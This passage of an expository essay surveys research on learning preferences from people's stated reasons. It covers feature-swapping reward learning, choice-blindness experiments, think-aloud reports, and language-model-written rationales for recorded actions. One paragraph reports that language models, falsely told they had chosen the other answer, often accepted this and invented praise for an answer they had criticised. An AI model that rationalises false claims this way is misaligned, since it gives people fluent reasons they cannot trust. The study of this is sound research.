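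For example, suppose someone prefers a mushroom with features (0, 1) to one with features (10, 2), and says that only the first feature matters. The program then swaps the second feature's values and adds the comparison that (0, 2) beats (10, 1). The mushrooms in the study had six features. If two mushrooms differ on all six and the person mentions only one, the program can swap some or all of the other five in 2^5 − 1 = 31 ways, so one answer produces 32 comparisons, including the original.

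In simulations, this method needed fewer comparisons than choices alone to learn an accurate reward function, especially when only a few features mattered. It also did better with answers from 36 people. But the researchers had told these people what to value by giving them a formula for how tasty each mushroom was. The test therefore shows that people can pass on a reason they have been given, which is easier than working out their own.

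The extra questions may not burden people much. People who compared the mushrooms feature by feature took longer and were more frustrated than people who only picked one. People who also described the important features had the most to do, but they did not differ significantly from those who only picked. With 12 people in each group, this result may well be due to chance.

It is also risky to assume that users don't care about anything they leave out of an explanation. Suppose LEAP's user explains the choice of three NOR gates over the AND/OR circuit by saying "fewer transistors". The NOR circuit also has a shorter longest path. The program would swap the two circuits' path lengths and conclude that the user also prefers 12 transistors and a path of four gates to 18 transistors and a path of two. But the user may care a lot about speed and have mentioned only the more obvious advantage.

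A reason can also show how strongly someone holds a preference. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), people compared clips of simulated driving and said whether they chose for safety, for instance because one car drove onto the grass. The program learns a reward function from these answers with the noisy-choice model. In one version, an ordinary preference gets a label of 0.75, which trains the program to predict that the person would choose that clip 75% of the time. This corresponds to a difference of about 1.1 between the two clips' total rewards. A preference based on safety gets a label of 1, which pushes the difference as high as the training allows.

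Kazantzidis and colleagues found that these reasons could make the program's driving significantly safer, though sometimes they worsened performance or another aspect of safety. The size of the effect depends on the labels, which the researchers chose. A driver who says "because it's safer" doesn't specify how much weight to give safety.

Some programs use language to work out which features matter in a demonstration. *Masked IRL* (2025) combines a person's instruction with a demonstration. The instruction helps the program ignore irrelevant parts of the scene, and the demonstration helps it interpret an ambiguous instruction.

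A program can also work out what to ask. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe that a feature people consistently optimize varies little between their demonstrations. If a designer's circuits all use about 9 units of power but range in area from 10 to 20, either area doesn't matter to the designer or the demonstrations haven't shown how it matters. Their robot explains in plain language which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. It recovered the reward function significantly better this way than by asking at random.

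Reasons can also help in training language models. Developers often train a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, also trained the model to explain why the preferred answer was better. The model needed about 3,000 pairs with explanations, compared with about 9,000 without them, to beat its starting version 60% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o.

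One of their results shows how naming a criterion can help. In one dataset, the preferred answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones, but a model trained only on the choices wrote answers more than five times as long as those from a model that also learned from explanations. Many of the explanations mentioned conciseness, a preference the first model had apparently failed to infer from the pairs.

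The content of the explanations mattered too. A model trained on explanations shuffled so that they no longer matched the answers lost 99% of its comparisons with the original, and one trained on explanations with their meaning reversed lost 87%. The original explanations were useful for training, but they weren't necessarily anyone's reasons for choosing, because a language model wrote them all after seeing which answer was preferred.

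### Do people know their own reasons?

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little direct access to the causes of their choices. In one of their experiments, people chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They explained their choices by differences in quality, and nobody mentioned the position of the stockings.

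Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation infer a plausible reason from general ideas about what makes stockings good, much as an onlooker would. If so, a designer's explanation is also partly a guess, though the designer has more to base it on than an observer with one drawing.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested people's explanations more directly by showing them pairs of photographs of faces and asking which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On a few trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and often gave confident reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness.

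In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with the kind of task companies use to collect AI training data. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, a new page showed the selected answer by itself and asked why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead. People reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

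Wu then had language models sort the written reasons by which answer they described, and checked the results by hand.

| The written reason | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported that the answer was the wrong one | 18 | 9% |
| Described the answer the person had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the answer the person had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Was too vague to match either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

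People gave a reason that clearly fitted the rejected answer in about a fifth of cases. In about a third, they described the answer they had actually chosen, so they apparently remembered something about it even though they didn't report the swap. The most common response was something like "Good response. I like it", which would tell a learner almost nothing even without a swap.

These people may not have cared much about their choices. They agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. People notice more swaps when the subject matters to them. In studies of moral and political attitudes, they noticed 33% to 50% of swaps at the time. A designer who had spent a week on a circuit would probably notice if it were swapped for a different one.

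Choice blindness shows that people can give a fluent, confident reason that can't be true, so an observer shouldn't treat fluency or confidence as evidence that a reason is true. It doesn't show that people are usually wrong about choices they did make.

Critics of Nisbett and Wilson objected that many of the pair's experiments asked participants for something they couldn't have known. In 1978, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out that Nisbett and Wilson often found an influence by comparing two groups, while each participant had been in only one. Similarly, a designer who has always worked with one data sheet can't tell from experience how a different layout would have affected their choice.

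In "Verbal Reports as Data" (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are paying attention to while they do a task. Reports become unreliable when an interviewer asks much later, or asks about something the person never noticed, because the person then has to infer an answer. Asking people to explain themselves as they work can change how they work, whereas asking them just to say their thoughts aloud mostly slows them down. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best reviewed 94 studies in 2011, and their results supported this distinction.

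An observer should therefore ask the designer to think aloud while comparing the circuits, instead of asking for a justification the next day. If the designer says "B runs too hot" and then "C won't fit", the observer learns which circuits the designer considered and which criteria came to mind. The observer still won't learn about influences the designer didn't notice, such as the order of the list. Ericsson and Simon also recognized that people can report little about steps they have practised until they are automatic. This is a problem for studying experts, who do much of their work automatically.

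### When a model writes the reason

Reasons given at the time of an action are scarce because collecting them means interrupting people. In *OPeRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), shoppers installed a browser plugin that recorded what they did on Amazon over four weeks. After certain kinds of action, the plugin had an 8% chance of asking for a reason. The full dataset has 28,904 actions by 51 people but only 604 reasons, and a cleaned version has 5,856 actions and 207 reasons.

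Researchers who want a reason for every action can have a language model write the missing ones. *Customer-R1* (2025) gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet the web page, the action the shopper took, and some examples from real users, then asks it for the shopper's reason.

STaR, a 2022 method for teaching language models to reason, made this technique well known. The model answers a question and writes out its reasoning, and the program keeps the reasoning if the answer is right. If the answer is wrong, the program gives the model the right one and asks for reasoning that leads to it, a step called rationalization. It then trains the model on this reasoning as though the model had never seen the answer. On a set of common-sense questions, rationalization raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. STaR was designed to produce right answers, so it didn't matter whether anyone had ever reasoned the way the model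 described.

In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to recordings of people using computers. They collected 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps each. For each step, they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the goal, the screenshots, the earlier actions and the action the person took next, with a red marker showing the location of any click. The model then wrote an "inner monologue" leading up to that action. They left out steps that a separate check flagged as wrong or redundant.

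The added text seems to have helped a great deal. An agent trained on about 27,000 recordings without it completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, while one trained with the full method on a similar number of recordings completed 18.5%. The full method also changed other things, such as how many earlier screenshots the agent could see, so the added text may not account for the whole difference.

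Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, made a cleaner comparison by training models to predict what Amazon shoppers would do next, with and without reasons that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written for 230,965 recorded actions. The table also gives an F1 score, out of 100, for predicting whether a session would end in a purchase. F1 penalizes both missed purchases and false alarms.

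| Model | Next action, no reasons | Next action, with reasons | Purchase score, no reasons | Purchase score, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.7% | 17.3% | 26.9 | 33.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.2% | 15.8% | 18.0 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 15.8% | 4.7 | 34.0 |

All three models improved, and the one that did worst without reasons gained the most. Lu, Huang and colleagues say they did not intend the reasons to reproduce what shoppers were thinking. The reasons may help simply by describing what is on the page and what somebody might be trying to do there.

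In a related test, shoppers' own reasons made no clear difference to how well models predicted their next action. Wang, Lu and colleagues gave four untrained models a shopper's history with and without the reasons the shopper had given so far. Two models did slightly better with the reasons and two slightly worse. Shoppers had given reasons for fewer than 4% of the actions, so the test could hardly have detected a difference, and it doesn't show that model-written reasons are better than shoppers' own.

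### Why a reason that fits the action can still be wrong

A reason written to fit a known action can have the same limit as LEAP. For example, someone can reopen a browser tab they have just closed by pressing Ctrl+Shift+T or by finding it in the history menu. Wang, Wang and colleagues report that their agent sometimes used the shortcut and sometimes the menu. If a recording shows a person opening the menu, a model might write "I need the closed tab, and the history menu lists it." This is true and leads to the recorded click, but it explains only why the menu works, not why the person chose it over the shortcut. They may not know the shortcut, or may want to look through the list.

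A researcher could use a stricter test. After one model has written a reason, a second model gets the reason and the list of options, without the action, and has to work out what the person did. "The history menu lists it" would fail if the writer had to leave out the name of the menu, because "I need the closed tab" fits the shortcut equally well. But this test only removes reasons that don't single out the action. For the designer who chose circuit A over B and C, it would accept all of these:

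- "I want a low total of area and power, and power matters rather more."
- "I want the smallest circuit that uses no more than 10 units of power."
- "I want the circuit that looks most like the one next to it", if that happens to be A.

To choose among them, a researcher has to see which one predicts the designer's choices in new cases, such as the choice between F and G.

A model can also write a convincing reason for an action that never happened. Wu had 15 language models choose between two answers, then calmly told each model that it had chosen the other one. Most of them objected if their original reasoning was still in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time with its reasoning present, but 51.7% of the time when the conversation contained only its choice. In an earlier trial, DeepSeek-V3 called one answer vague and repetitive, then praised it as clear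 and focused after the experimenter said the model had chosen it.

Asking a model for a reason can change what it does. In an experiment on attitudes to affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that asking models to give a reason before answering changed between a fifth and more than a third of their main choices. A researcher who uses a model to imitate people can't assume that asking it for an explanation leaves its behaviour unchanged.

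Sometimes the prompt supplies the reason. *Shop-R1* (2025) asks a model to predict the reason for each of a shopper's actions, but the prompt already includes a reason for closing the browser: "it means that you didn't find any desired product". People also close a browser because they are interrupted or were only checking a price. A model trained on these reasons would learn that everyone who closes the browser failed to find a product they wanted, and no recorded action would contradict this.

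### Checking the model's reasons against people's own

In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) compared a model's reasons with those of real people. They showed 94 women in India three ideas for a sunscreen. Each woman rated how likely she was to buy each one, from 1 to 5, and explained why. Language models that couldn't see the ratings sorted the explanations into seven kinds of reason, such as price, trust in the evidence and how the product would feel in daily use. The models also marked each reason as counting for or against the product.

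The women's reasons helped predict their ratings. When a program was given each woman's background and the product description, its predictions of her ratings were off by 0.86 points on average. Adding her reasons reduced this to 0.63. The women gave their reasons after their ratings, so some women may only have been justifying the number they had just chosen.

The researchers then asked a model to predict the reasons in 30 difficult cases, given only the woman's background and the product description.

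| Reasons given to the program | Average error in the predicted rating |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.28 |
| None | 1.76 |
| Another woman's, at random | 1.85 |
| The model's prediction | 2.28 |

The model's reasons were worse than no reasons at all. On average, the woman and the model shared only about a fifth of all the reasons they gave between them, and the model never got the complete set right. It tended to repeat the product's selling points. One woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, while a model might count them in the product's favour because the advertisement presented them as a benefit.

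This was a harder task than the one in *OpenCUA* or the shopping studies, because the model wasn't told what the woman had decided. A model told she had rejected the sunscreen would probably stop praising it, but it would still have to guess whether she objected to the price, the evidence or the feel. The obvious next test is to give a model the action, have it write a reason, and compare it with the one the person gave at the time. Lu, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't done this, though the 604 reasons in *OPeRA* would make it possible.

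A researcher can also find the reason through statistical analysis and use a language model only to put it into words. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) does this, taking the criterion behind each judgement from an analysis of 4.7 million human judgements. Training on these explanations made several models agree better with people, even though the wording was often imperfect. The criterion at least comes from what people did, but it describes a consensus among many people, so a designer who chose circuit A for an unusual reason would get the usual explanation.
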